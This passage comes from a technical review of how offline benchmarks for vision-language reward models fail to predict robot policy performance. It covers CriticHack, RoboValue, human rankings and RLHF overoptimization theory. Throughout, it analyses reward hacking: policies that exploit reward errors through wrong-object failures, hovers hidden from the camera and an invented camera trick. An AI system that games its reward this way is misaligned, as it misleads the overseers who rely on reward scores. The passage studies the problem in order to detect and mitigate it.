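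This re-rendered reward lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. For three drawer policies trained on it, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, nearly the same as with the ground-truth reward. In the stacking experiment where decoy stacks had risen to 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real Franka arm, policies trained on the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, versus 24.2% for the original Robometer policies.

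Two control experiments support the explanation. The first rendered the frames again without moving anything back, which did not help. In stacking, policies trained this way made 47 to 91 decoy stacks in 128 attempts. The second gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, this reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512, because the base policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, and those received no reward.

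Re-rendering needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore and edit every scene, so it would not work directly for training on a real robot. It also hides any movement of unnamed objects from the reward, so a robot that opened the correct drawer but knocked something else over could still receive a high score.

### Outcomes that the check can miss

CriticHack covers two simulated tasks, and the robot trials repeat only the drawer task. The scenes also made wrong-object failures likely, because the upper drawer was already partly open and half of the stacking demonstrations used the decoy. Other tasks might show a smaller effect or none.

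More fundamentally, the developer has to name the harmful outcome before running the check. If they have not thought to make opening the upper drawer a separate class, those rollouts are grouped with the ordinary failures, and averaging hides their high scores. The base policy must also produce the outcome often enough for the developer to measure its mean score, so the check misses any behaviour that appears only during training.

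Even a correctly named class can change during training. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, studied a simulated robot that had to release a cube inside a tray. In one kind of failure, a "hover", the robot kept holding the cube above the tray floor. They used a fixed vision-language model to judge the final image but trained the policy only on successes the simulator confirmed, so the judge's errors could not affect training.

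With this training, success rose from 66.8% to 97.0% and hovers fell from 15.9% of attempts to 1.8%. But the judge accepted 50.0% of the remaining hovers as successes, up from 31.1% without the training. A larger share of them were now below the tray's rim, where the rim hid the gap under the cube from the camera. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it.

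A mean score for "hovers" measured before training would therefore describe a different mixture from the one the reward later judges. In further experiments, the judge also chose the training data. Guan and colleagues tried to forecast the results by assuming that the judge would always accept the same share of each type of failure. In one setting, they forecast that 0.3% of final attempts would be failures of the types under study, but 16.0% were. Across eight settings, forecasts were more accurate when the acceptance rates came from the starting policy's own attempts, with an average error of 3.9 points instead of 5.1. This supports Luo and colleagues' decision to score the base policy's rollouts. However, the policy in these tray experiments was a scripted controller with a few adjustable settings, and a neural network might change in other ways.

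## RoboValue and human rankings: offline tests that disagree

If two offline tests rank the same rewards differently, at most one of them can match the ranking of the policies trained on those rewards. RoboValue, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, contains many such disagreements. They tested 17 models on it without any example of the task and 7 with one demonstration per task. They trained no policies, so their results don't show which test, if any, matches how well the policies perform.

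### What RoboValue measures

The benchmark has 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 15 simulated and 20 real, with 2,792 test rollouts. Some are ordinary successes. In others the operator makes a mistake on purpose, then ignores it, corrects it, or tries to correct it and fails. The measures fall into four groups:

- Task understanding: whether successes score above failures, and whether the score depends on the instruction.
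- Progress: VOC and two variants of it.
- Failure and recovery: whether predicted progress falls when a mistake happens, and recovers only if the correction works.
- Consistency: whether predictions are steady, and whether a subtask earns the same credit when the robot does it earlier or later.

The table shows five of the measures, multiplied by 100, for the eight dedicated robot rewards that had a VOC above 70 without a demonstration. Flora grades partial outcomes, and RynnValue predicts the time until the task is done. The TOPReward versions use Qwen3-VL models with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

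| Reward | Success above failure | Counterfactual instructions | VOC | VOC with reversal | Memory VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 90.0 | 69.5 | 94.2 | 83.4 | 90.5 |
| TOPReward-32B | 59.8 | 25.6 | 93.6 | 25.3 | 90.7 |
| Robometer | 81.3 | 29.3 | 86.1 | 89.4 | 2.4 |
| RoboReward 8B | 31.3 | 12.8 | 83.4 | 43.0 | 81.8 |
| RoboReward 4B | 28.1 | 9.1 | 82.8 | 44.2 | 81.5 |
| TOPReward-8B | 67.0 | 31.3 | 81.5 | 38.8 | 39.1 |
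| RynnValue-8B | 80.4 | 46.2 | 73.5 | 83.1 | −24.7 |
| RynnValue-4B | 82.1 | 56.0 | 73.2 | 81.7 | −23.9 |

### Reversed videos and repeated actions

For the reversal test, which the paper calls Cycle-VOC, the team play a successful video forwards and then straight backwards, as one continuous clip. Predicted progress should rise in the first half and fall in the second. The score is the average of two rank correlations:

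Cycle-VOC = ½ (ρ with rising progress, first half + ρ with falling progress, second half)

A reward that simply rises with time scores 100 on the first half and −100 on the second, so its overall score is 0, even though its ordinary VOC is perfect.

TOPReward-32B comes fairly close to this. If its first half scored about the same as its ordinary VOC of 93.6, its second half scored about 2 × 25.3 − 93.6 = −43, meaning its predictions mostly kept rising while the video showed the task being undone. The same calculation gives Robometer about +93 for the second half. That score may overstate how well Robometer detects lost progress on real robots, because Liang and colleagues trained it on rewound videos much like those in the test, and a real robot rarely undoes its work by retracing its exact path.

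Memory VOC is ordinary VOC on long tasks in which the robot repeats actions and returns to positions that look alike. The current image doesn't show how much of the task is done, so the reward has to use what happened earlier. Robometer's score of 2.4 suggests that it doesn't use this history. But a reward that rises with time also scores 100 on this test, so TOPReward-32B's 90.7 is weak evidence of memory. High scores on both the reversal and memory tests are more convincing. Flora scored high on both, as did GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model that scored 96.2 under reversal and 89.8 for memory.

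VOC was also a poor guide to how a reward handles recovery. A reward passes the recovery test only if its predictions move the right way at every stage of a mistake and what follows. TOPReward-32B passed 16.0% of the time, about as often as random numbers (16.8%). RoboFAC, a model trained to explain robot failures, passed 33.8% of the time despite a VOC of only 20.4.

### A rank correlation between two columns

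The rows in the table are in order of VOC, so their VOC ranks are 1 to 8. Their ranks under reversal are 2, 8, 1, 6, 5, 7, 3 and 4. The differences are 1, 6, 2, 2, 0, 1, 4 and 4, and their squares add up to 78. The rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × 78 / (8 × 63) = 0.07

so the two orders are almost unrelated.

This limits how well both scores could forecast training. Suppose someone trained a policy on each of the eight rewards, and the policies' success had a rank correlation of a with one score and b with the other. The three correlations must satisfy

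ρ ≥ ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a and b are equal, neither can exceed √((1 + ρ)/2), which is 0.73 here. If one were 0.9, the other could be at most 0.50. The reversal and memory columns agree even less, with a rank correlation of −0.45, so for them a and b could not both exceed 0.52.

Over all 17 models tested without a demonstration, VOC and reversal have a rank correlation of 0.65. The increase comes partly from models such as LIV, which score poorly on both. The two tests largely agree on which rewards are poor but rank the decent ones differently, and developers usually have to choose among the decent ones.

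The benchmark's settings do not seem to explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues varied sampling rates, window lengths and similar choices for four of the models, and 252 of 262 pairwise orderings stayed the same.

### Changing the instruction instead of the video

The counterfactual test measures how much the predicted score rises from the start to the end of a successful video. The test is run with the true instruction and with four false ones, which change the object, action, placement or a constraint. The reward passes only if the score rises more with the true instruction than with any of the false ones. Random scores pass about one time in five.

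Robometer passed 29.3% of the time, although it scored successes above failures in 81.3% of pairs. Its main weakness was detecting when an instruction named the wrong object. It scored the true instruction above one with a different action 84.8% of the time, but above one with a different object only 54.3% of the time. This fits Luo and colleagues' results on the drawer task.

However, this test compares two instructions for the same video, and policy training compares different videos under the same instruction. An invented reward shows the difference:

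| Instruction | Video of the red cup on the tray | Video of the blue cup on the tray |
|---|---|---|
| put the red cup on the tray | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| put the blue cup on the tray | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The red-cup video fails the test because the false instruction scores higher than the true one (0.7 against 0.6). Yet a policy trained with the true instruction earns more for the red cup (0.6) than for the blue cup (0.3), as it should. If the blue cup earned 0.8 under the true instruction and the false instruction scored 0.5 on the red-cup video, the video would pass, but training would favour the blue cup. A low counterfactual score is a good reason to check how a reward treats wrong-object rollouts, but it can't replace that check.

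Some faults also matter only for some uses. The 8-billion-parameter preview of Robo-Dopamine 2.0, which is given a demonstration of the task, scored successes above failures in 86.4% of pairs but passed the counterfactual test only 1.2% of the time. Its scores seem to depend mostly on the demonstration and very little on the instruction. This might not harm a policy that learns a single task, as long as the demonstration shows that task.

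### Ties in RoboReward's scores

RoboReward appears to distinguish success from failure worse than chance, scoring 28.1 and 31.3 against 52.3 for random numbers. Ties are a likely reason, because RoboReward uses only five different scores and a tie between a success and a failure earns no credit on this measure, compared with half credit in AUROC. For RoboReward 4B, the success scored higher in 28.1% of pairs, and any share of the remaining pairs could be ties, so its AUROC is between 0.28 and 0.64.

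For the counterfactual test, the paper gives the ties separately. When the false instruction changed only the object, the results were:

| Reward | True instruction higher | Tie | False instruction higher | With half credit for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 4B | 40.2% | 55.2% | 4.6% | 67.8% |
| RoboReward 8B | 35.5% | 50.2% | 14.3% | 60.6% |
| Robometer | 54.3% | 0.0% | 45.7% | 54.3% |

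Robometer ranks first when ties earn no credit and last when they earn half credit, though for changed actions and placements it stays ahead under both rules. Neither rule is clearly right for training, because a tie does not push a policy towards the wrong object but does not push it towards the right one either.

RoboReward does even worse on RoboValue's overall score. Liu and colleagues leave it out of the two consistency measures because its output is coarse, then count both as zero. RoboReward 8B gets 1.8 points, compared with 5.7 for LIV and 53.0 for Flora. Yet the same model greatly improved a real robot's policies in tests by Lee and colleagues. They used it as designed, with one score at the end of each attempt, whereas RoboValue queries it throughout the attempt.

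The overall score also depends on weights that the team chose without using training results. VOC counts for 2% of the score, telling success from failure for 7.5%, and counterfactual instructions for 15%.

### The same rewards on different benchmarks

The two sizes of RoboReward change places from test to test.

| Test | RoboReward 4B | RoboReward 8B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboRewardBench, MAE | 0.845 | 0.665 | 8B |
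| Robometer's new scenes, Kendall's tau | 0.50 | 0.47 | 4B |
| Robometer's new scenes, VOC | 0.88 | 0.88 | tie |
| RoboValue, success above failure | 28.1 | 31.3 | 8B |
| RoboValue, VOC with reversal | 44.2 | 43.0 | 4B |

The gap between the 4B and 8B models is large only on RoboRewardBench. Both were trained on data from the same sources as that benchmark, so the larger model may have gained an advantage that does not carry over to new scenes. The choice of test affected which model each team used. Lee and colleagues used the 8B model on their robot, while Liang and colleagues picked the 4B model as the strongest competitor to Robometer. Neither team trained policies with both models.

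TOPReward's results vary much more. It had a VOC of 0.94 on Chen and colleagues' benchmark, where Robometer had 0.86. On Liang and colleagues' recordings from new scenes, TOPReward had 0.40 and Robometer 0.94. Each team's reward came first on its own data. The formula may explain part of this, because Liang and colleagues use a Pearson version of VOC, which falls when predictions rise in the right order but not in a straight line. TOPReward's log-probabilities could easily rise that way.

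### Agreement with human rankings

The correct answers in all these tests come from time order, success labels or a rubric. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) instead compared rewards with people's judgements in *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They used recordings from RoboArena, where an evaluator rates several policies' attempts at the same task from 0 to 100. They measured the share of pairs of attempts that the reward put in the same order as the evaluator, excluding pairs the evaluator rated equally.

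The team tested three rewards: Ma and colleagues' shuffled-frame method with GPT-5, Robo-Dopamine, and ReWiND, which learns from successful demonstrations and artificially spoiled copies of them. On picking up and placing objects, the three agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs. Agreement fell to 60% to about 65% on pouring and on turning objects over, and to 52% to 62% on tool use, where guessing would give 50%. Kendall's tau, which is twice the agreement minus 1, ranges from 0.44 to 0.54 for picking and placing and from 0.04 to 0.24 for tool use.

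In one video, a robot had to lift a lid with both hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three rewards kept rising. In another, a robot spilled some nuts outside the plate while pouring them from a cup, but two of the rewards kept rising. Tian and colleagues point out that VOC often misses such faults.

Their scoring method may account for some of the disagreement. They add up a reward's predictions over all frames, so a slow failure can score higher than a quick success. For example, a failure with thirty frames at 0.3 scores 9, while a success with ten frames at 0.5 scores 5. Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only the final predictions. However, a policy rewarded at every step does learn from the sum.

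The paper argues that reward models score attempts too highly because their training data contain few real failures. To test this, the team showed GPT-5 examples of failure before asking it to score new attempts. Written descriptions barely helped. Adding videos of failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding frame-by-frame rewards for a bad attempt improved it by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use. The team chose those frame-by-frame rewards using human preferences from the evaluation tasks, so the last gain may be smaller on tasks without human rankings. They did not train policies to test whether closer agreement with people improves performance.

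### Choosing a training method by offline scores

Researchers also use offline scores to decide how to train a reward in the first place. Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, compared six loss functions, most of them taken from earlier reward models. They kept the image-text model (SigLIP2) and the 132 MetaWorld demonstrations the same, so that differences in model or data could not explain the results. The simplest of the six was the triplet loss:

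L = max(0, S(v, xᵢ) − S(v, xⱼ) + α)

Here v is the instruction, xᵢ is an earlier frame, xⱼ is a later frame, and S is a frame's similarity to the instruction. The loss is zero when the later frame matches the instruction better than the earlier one by at least α.

The team tested the rewards on three tasks left out of training. Pair accuracy is the percentage of pairs of moments in which the reward gives a higher score to the moment with the higher ground-truth reward. The team measured it on 10,000 pairs per task from random and clumsy rollouts, and calculated VOC, also reported as a percentage, on expert rollouts.

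| Loss | Pair accuracy | VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet | 68.9 | 62.6 |
| R3M | 66.4 | 61.4 |
| TCN with text | 65.9 | 60.4 |
| VIP with text | 58.1 | 32.4 |
| VIP with text and images | 56.1 | 28.5 |
| LIV | 52.1 | 34.0 |

On these averages, the two tests give similar rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but their results differ on individual tasks. With all camera views combined, the triplet reward had similar pair accuracy for opening a drawer (67.0) and a door (65.0), but its VOC was 90.2 for the drawer and 6.7 for the door. The VOC of every other reward also dropped sharply on the door.

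Roy and colleagues conclude that the triplet loss can outperform more complex methods. They concede that pair accuracy does not necessarily show whether a reward can guide an agent, and they use VOC to judge this instead of training an agent. But the triplet loss trains a reward to rank later frames above earlier ones, which is nearly what VOC measures. It is still unknown whether rewards trained with this loss also produce better policies.

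### The case for diagnostic scores

These benchmarks have a good defense against the complaint that they train no policies, because separate tests can identify a reward's specific faults. A success rate combines every strength and fault of a reward in one number, so if a policy fails, the rate alone doesn't show whether the reward ignored the named object, missed a dropped part or gave credit for a correction that didn't work. Each fault suggests a different remedy. Liu and colleagues, for example, recommend training examples that keep the video and change one requirement in the instruction.

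Averages can also hide rare but important moments. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) released 3,156 robot recordings with mistakes marked frame by frame. For the parcel-handling task, they marked 461 frames as mistakes and assigned 584,348 to a stage. A reward could therefore misjudge every mistake with little change in its average error.

One experiment that trained policies supports this defence. In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied human demonstrations in which the operator makes a mistake and tries again. They marked the start of each retry and trained a reward, ReTVL, to dip there and recover afterwards. They compared it with RECAP-Value, their version of an existing progress reward, on four real-robot tasks. They trained the policies by weighted cloning of the same demonstrations. "Drop score" measures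 how well falls in the prediction match the marked retries.

| Reward | VOC | Success detection | Drop score | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain cloning) | – | – | – | 41% |
| RECAP-Value | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.372 | 63% |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.797 | 80% |

The two rewards get similar results on the usual scores, but ReTVL has a higher drop score, and its policy did better on all four tasks. With 80 trials per reward, chance would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. However, this is only one pair of rewards, and Qin and colleagues trained ReTVL to do what the drop score measures. The policy trained with RECAP-Value also clearly outperformed plain cloning despite that reward's low drop score, so a reward can fail a diagnostic test and still be worth using.

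## Why low test error does not guarantee a good policy

Better benchmarks would not close the whole gap between offline scores and policy performance. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) states the central difficulty in its subtitle, which says that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Policy training searches for whatever behaviour the reward scores highest, and that behaviour may be missing from the previously collected test data.

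Most of the theory and nearly all of the large experiments on this problem come from research on language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a learned reward that stands in for people's preferences, and a rollout is the model's written answer to a prompt.

### Regret and average error

Regret is the true reward that a policy misses by not being the best one. If J(π) is the average true reward of policy π, π\* is the best policy and π̂ is the policy that training produces, then

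regret = J(π\*) − J(π̂)

If the true reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the best policy always succeeds, a policy that succeeds 70% of the time has a regret of 0.3.

Suppose π̂ earns the highest possible learned reward r̂. It then earns at least as much learned reward as π\*, so any shortfall in true reward r must come from scoring errors on the rollouts of one policy or the other:

regret ≤ E[|r̂ − r|] over π\*'s rollouts + E[|r̂ − r|] over π̂'s rollouts

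An offline test averages the same error over the test data. If every kind of behaviour makes up at least a fraction p of those data, neither average can exceed MAE/p, so regret is at most 2 × MAE/p. Under that condition, a low enough MAE guarantees a good policy. For example, if p is 1%, an MAE of 0.0005 limits regret to 0.1.

No fixed MAE is low enough to rule out large errors on individual behaviours in every test set. If a behaviour's share of the data is well below the MAE, the reward can be completely wrong about it without raising the average error much.

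### One rollout in a thousand

An invented example shows how bad the result can be. A robot has to put a cup on a tray, and the test data come from its base policy. In one rollout in a thousand, the robot holds the cup close to the camera, so the cup appears to be on the tray.

| Behaviour | Share of data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on tray | 40% | 1 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary failure | 59.9% | 0 | 0.05 |
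| Cup held near the camera | 0.1% | 0 | 1.00 |

The MAE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.599 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.051. The AUROC and the correlation with the true reward are both 0.998. Yet the policy that maximizes the learned reward always holds the cup near the camera and never succeeds, so its regret is 1, while the base policy succeeds 40% of the time. Removing the camera trick from the test data would lower the MAE only to 0.050. A random sample of 1,000 rollouts would have a 37% chance of containing no example of the trick.

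Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this danger by coverage. For a policy π and base policy π₀,

C(π) = E[π(τ)/π₀(τ)], over π's rollouts τ

A policy that always puts the cup on the tray has C = 1/0.4 = 2.5, and one that always uses the camera trick has C = 1/0.001 = 1,000. If ε² is the mean squared error on the base policy's rollouts, the average error on π's rollouts is at most √(C·ε²). Here ε² is 0.0035, so the average error is at most 0.09 for the policy that puts the cup on the tray. For the camera trick, the limit is 1.87, which is uninformative because errors on this scale cannot exceed 1.

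Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method of choosing among a model's answers can bring regret below about ¼√(C·ε²), where C is the coverage of the good policy used as the standard. A cautious method, which discounts high scores for rare answers, comes within a constant factor of this limit. A method that only maximizes the score has no such guarantee. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) makes the same distinction for training on recorded data. A greedy learner needs data that cover every policy it might choose, while a pessimistic learner needs coverage of just one good policy, along with a usable estimate of the reward's error in advance.

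Developers can assess coverage by sorting the base policy's rollouts by learned reward and checking how rare the top-scoring behaviours are. This can't reveal behaviours that the base policy never produced.

### More optimization, then worse results

How much damage the camera trick does depends on how hard the policy optimizes. Best-of-N selection is the simplest way to vary this. The base policy produces N rollouts and the reward picks the one with the highest score. In the example, the outcomes are:

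| N | Cup on tray | Camera trick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 98.4% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

The same reward is excellent at N = 10 and harmful at N = 1,000 because of overoptimization. The bound that Huang, Block and colleagues prove for best-of-N follows the same pattern. One term shrinks in proportion to C/N as good answers become easier to find, while the other grows in proportion to √(N·ε²).

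*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a usual pattern in RLHF, in which true quality improves for a while, then often declines as the learned reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training smaller reward models on its preferences. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

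Many training methods add the KL penalty from the CriticHack analysis. With this penalty, the best policy reweights the base policy's rollouts by exp(r̂/β). At 1/β = 10, the robot in the example would put the cup on the tray 99.6% of the time, so the penalty works well there.

But the penalty keeps the policy near the base policy, which may differ from the test data. Suppose the same test data came from another robot, so the measured MAE is still 0.051, but this base policy uses the camera trick in 10% of its rollouts and succeeds in 40%. At 1/β = 10, success rises to 71% and use of the trick rises to 29%. At 1/β = 50, success falls to 25%.

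The size of the largest errors matters too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the learned reward as true value plus an error. If the error has heavy tails, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls slowly as their size grows, some policies get enormous learned rewards under a KL penalty while their true value barely differs from the base policy's. Optimization can raise true value without limit if the error has light tails and is independent of true value.

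### What a correlation of 0.998 guarantees

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, relate true improvement to the correlation ρ between learned and true reward on the base policy's behaviour. If each gain is in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [learned gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence χ² equals C − 1 and measures how far the new policy has moved. In the cup example, the honest policy gains 1.22 standard deviations of learned reward and the second term subtracts only 0.08, so the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 1.14. The camera trick has a larger learned gain, 1.34, but its second term is 2.15. Even with the same near-perfect correlation, the formula therefore allows a true loss of up to 0.82, which is the loss that actually occurs.

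Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on this formula in several simulations, using rewards that correlate with the true one under the base policy. The table shows the true reward, and higher is better. In the gridworld, a robot is supposed to water tomatoes, but it also earns reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.

| Task | Base policy | Flawed reward alone | Flawed reward with χ² penalty | True reward |
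|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the flawed reward alone left every policy far worse than it began. The penalty in the table applies to the states a policy visits as well as its actions. On insulin dosing, the same penalty applied only to the choice of action gave −74.8, no better than the base policy, because slightly smaller doses at each step add up to very different glucose levels. (The later *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies directly on a pessimistic bound of this kind.)

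### Errors among the highest scores

Average error would be a good guide if errors were pure noise. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, work out this case. They let the learned reward be the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. On average, the share of a gain in learned reward that is real is then

d = σᵣ²/(σᵣ² + σ²)

where σᵣ² is the variance of the true reward and σ² that of the noise. Pair accuracy, here for pairs of answers, depends on the same two numbers, and the relation simplifies to d = cos²(180° × (1 − accuracy)). At 90% accuracy, 90% of the gain is real. At 75% accuracy, half of it is.

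In this idealized case, accuracy predicts results exactly and true reward never falls. In experiments, however, Wen and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy behaved quite differently, and true reward clearly fell with some of them. Real errors cluster in certain kinds of behaviour, and training moves the policy towards the clusters with high scores.

Errors at the top of the scale should therefore count for more. Wen and colleagues built test sets from answers of different quality. For best-of-N, accuracy predicted results best when the test compared middling answers with poor ones. For PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Luo and colleagues used on their robot policies, accuracy predicted results best when the test compared top answers with middling ones. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO's more aggressive optimization, which takes the policy into the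 range of top answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) likewise criticizes the usual comparison of mean rewards because it misses errors among high scores, and compares whole distributions instead.

A simple check for robots is to count the failures among the highest-scoring tenth of the base policy's rollouts. In CriticHack's second drawer layout, for example, most of the rollouts with the very highest scores were wrong-object failures.

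### An accurate reward that trains slowly

A reward can also disappoint without a single ranking error. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that training is slow if the reward barely separates the rollouts that the policy actually produces. They measure the separation by reward variance:

Var(r̂) = E[(r̂(τ) − mean)²] = ½ E[(r̂(τ) − r̂(τ′))²]

where τ and τ′ are independent rollouts of the current policy. Policy-gradient methods learn from differences in reward, so small differences produce small updates. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of order Var(r̂)^(−1/3), with the variance taken over the base policy's outputs and averaged over prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times as long. The limit applies to the true reward as well as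 the learned one.

Consider two invented rewards for the same base policy:

| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Reward X | Reward Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary failure | 72% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Failure hidden from the camera | 8% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

X ranks every success above every failure, while Y gets 10% of those pairs wrong. The variance is 0.000064 for X and 0.139 for Y. For a softmax policy that chooses among the three behaviours and is trained by plain gradient ascent, success at first rises about 44 times as fast under Y, so Y produces the better policy if training is short. Longer training under Y favours the hidden failures, and X then produces the better policy.

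Multiplying X by 50 would remove its disadvantage, and many training algorithms do rescale rewards. Rescaling helps less when a reward's small differences are mostly noise, because it enlarges the noise too. A single scale for all tasks also fails if the reward separates experts from beginners but gives nearly equal scores to everything one policy does.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using another reward model as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on comparisons of the policy's own answers, other models' answers, or a mixture of both. They built a sixth reward by moving the ground-truth scores closer together without changing their order. All the rewards had the same overall scale.

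| Share of training comparisons from the policy | Variance | Accuracy, policy's answers | Accuracy, other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ground truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on other answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The squeezed reward probably accounts for much of the negative correlation. Among the five trained models, the rewards rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own answers, so we can't tell from those models alone which of the two matters.

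These results show the risk of testing a reward model on answers that the policy did not generate. The model with the best accuracy on those answers had the worst accuracy on the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this one produced poorly performing policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

The best reward can change from one base policy to another because reward variance depends on the policy. If a robot never grasps a cup, a reward that grades only the cup's final placement is of little use, since every rollout gets about the same score. The same reward may be ideal for a robot that usually grasps the cup. Razin and colleagues prove that such reversals exist. In their experiments with four public reward models, which one produced the highest true reward also depended on the language model being trained. Training on the reward model with the most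 variance raised that model's score fastest, but it was too inaccurate to produce the highest true reward.

Before training, a developer can score a batch of the base policy's rollouts of one task and compute the spread of the scores. The spread should be large compared with how much scores vary between rollouts of equal quality.

### Accuracy and results in language models

The language-model experiments compare far more rewards than any robot study. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of deliberately reversed labels. Each model served in turn as the ground truth for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. They measured the share of the possible true gain that a policy achieved:

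share = (J(π̂) − J(π₀)) / (J(π\*) − J(π₀))

Here π\* is a policy trained on the ground truth with the same settings. Accuracy had a Pearson correlation with this share of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO, so a linear fit accounts for 57% and 41% of the variation, respectively. The 90 pairs share only ten models, so these figures are less certain than the number of pairs suggests.

Testing on answers from the policy's own model did not consistently improve the forecasts, contrary to what the theory suggests. This may be because randomly reversed labels spread errors over all kinds of answers, so the source of the test answers matters less. The prompts did matter for PPO, where the correlation weakened steadily as reworded prompts replaced more of the original test prompts.

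*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 16 test designs predicted overoptimization for the same 14 reward models on mathematics problems. It plotted learned and true reward against the amount of optimization, and measured overoptimization as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true-reward curve. The table shows four of the designs, with results for one of the two policies.

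| Correct answers in the test | Wrong answers in the test | r² with overoptimization |
|---|---|---|
| Human solution | One, from a raw GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, one answer in three styles | 0.21 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | 0.82 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from various models | 0.94 |

RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, compares short human solutions with long wrong answers, so a reward model can score well by preferring shorter answers. Robot benchmarks that compare smooth human demonstrations with a policy's clumsy failures have a similar weakness.

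Kim and colleagues found that a benchmark design with an r² near 0.9 for overoptimization reached only 0.74 for results after PPO, while another design exceeded 0.83. They warn against tuning a benchmark to one measure of success, because the training algorithm and its settings also affect the outcome.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a benchmark score can predict how well a reward model selects answers better than it predicts how well the model trains a policy. Across 113 reward models, the score had a correlation of 0.87 with results when each model picked the best of 16 answers. In PPO training with 17 of the models, low scores roughly predicted poor results, but models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good policies. Some top-scoring models did not improve the policy at all. This happened mainly when the reward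 model and the policy started from different versions of a language model, and to a lesser degree when the reward model's training prompts differed from the policy's.

Best-of-N results are easier to predict than PPO results because the answers come from an unchanged policy and only their order matters. A perfectly accurate reward is therefore always the best choice for Best-of-N, regardless of its variance. PPO changes the policy and also depends on the size of the differences between rewards. The range of rewards also matters, as with the RoboReward checkpoints. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

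### From written answers to robot videos

The mathematics applies directly to vision-language rewards, because none of it depends on whether the input is text or video. Luo and colleagues cite Fluri's result as background, but their drawer experiment differs from the camera trick. The base policy often opened the wrong drawer, so the data covered that mistake well and only averaging hid the error.

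The numerical results are less likely to transfer to robots. A correlation of 0.87 for best-of-N is weak evidence about a robot that can't try 16 grasps and keep only the best one. DSRL, which leaves the base policy's weights unchanged, may be the closest robot equivalent to best-of-N, but nobody has compared it with full retraining on the same set of rewards. The effect of shared ancestry may not transfer either, since a robot policy and its reward model often have little in common.

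Two differences could make robots harder to predict than chatbots. Most of this theory treats a chatbot's answer as a single choice, while a robot makes hundreds of choices in a row, so small changes can accumulate, as they did with insulin. Rewards given at every step also add up. Most vision-language rewards have a fixed maximum, which rules out heavy-tailed errors in any single score, but a small error repeated for 300 steps can outweigh the reward for finishing.

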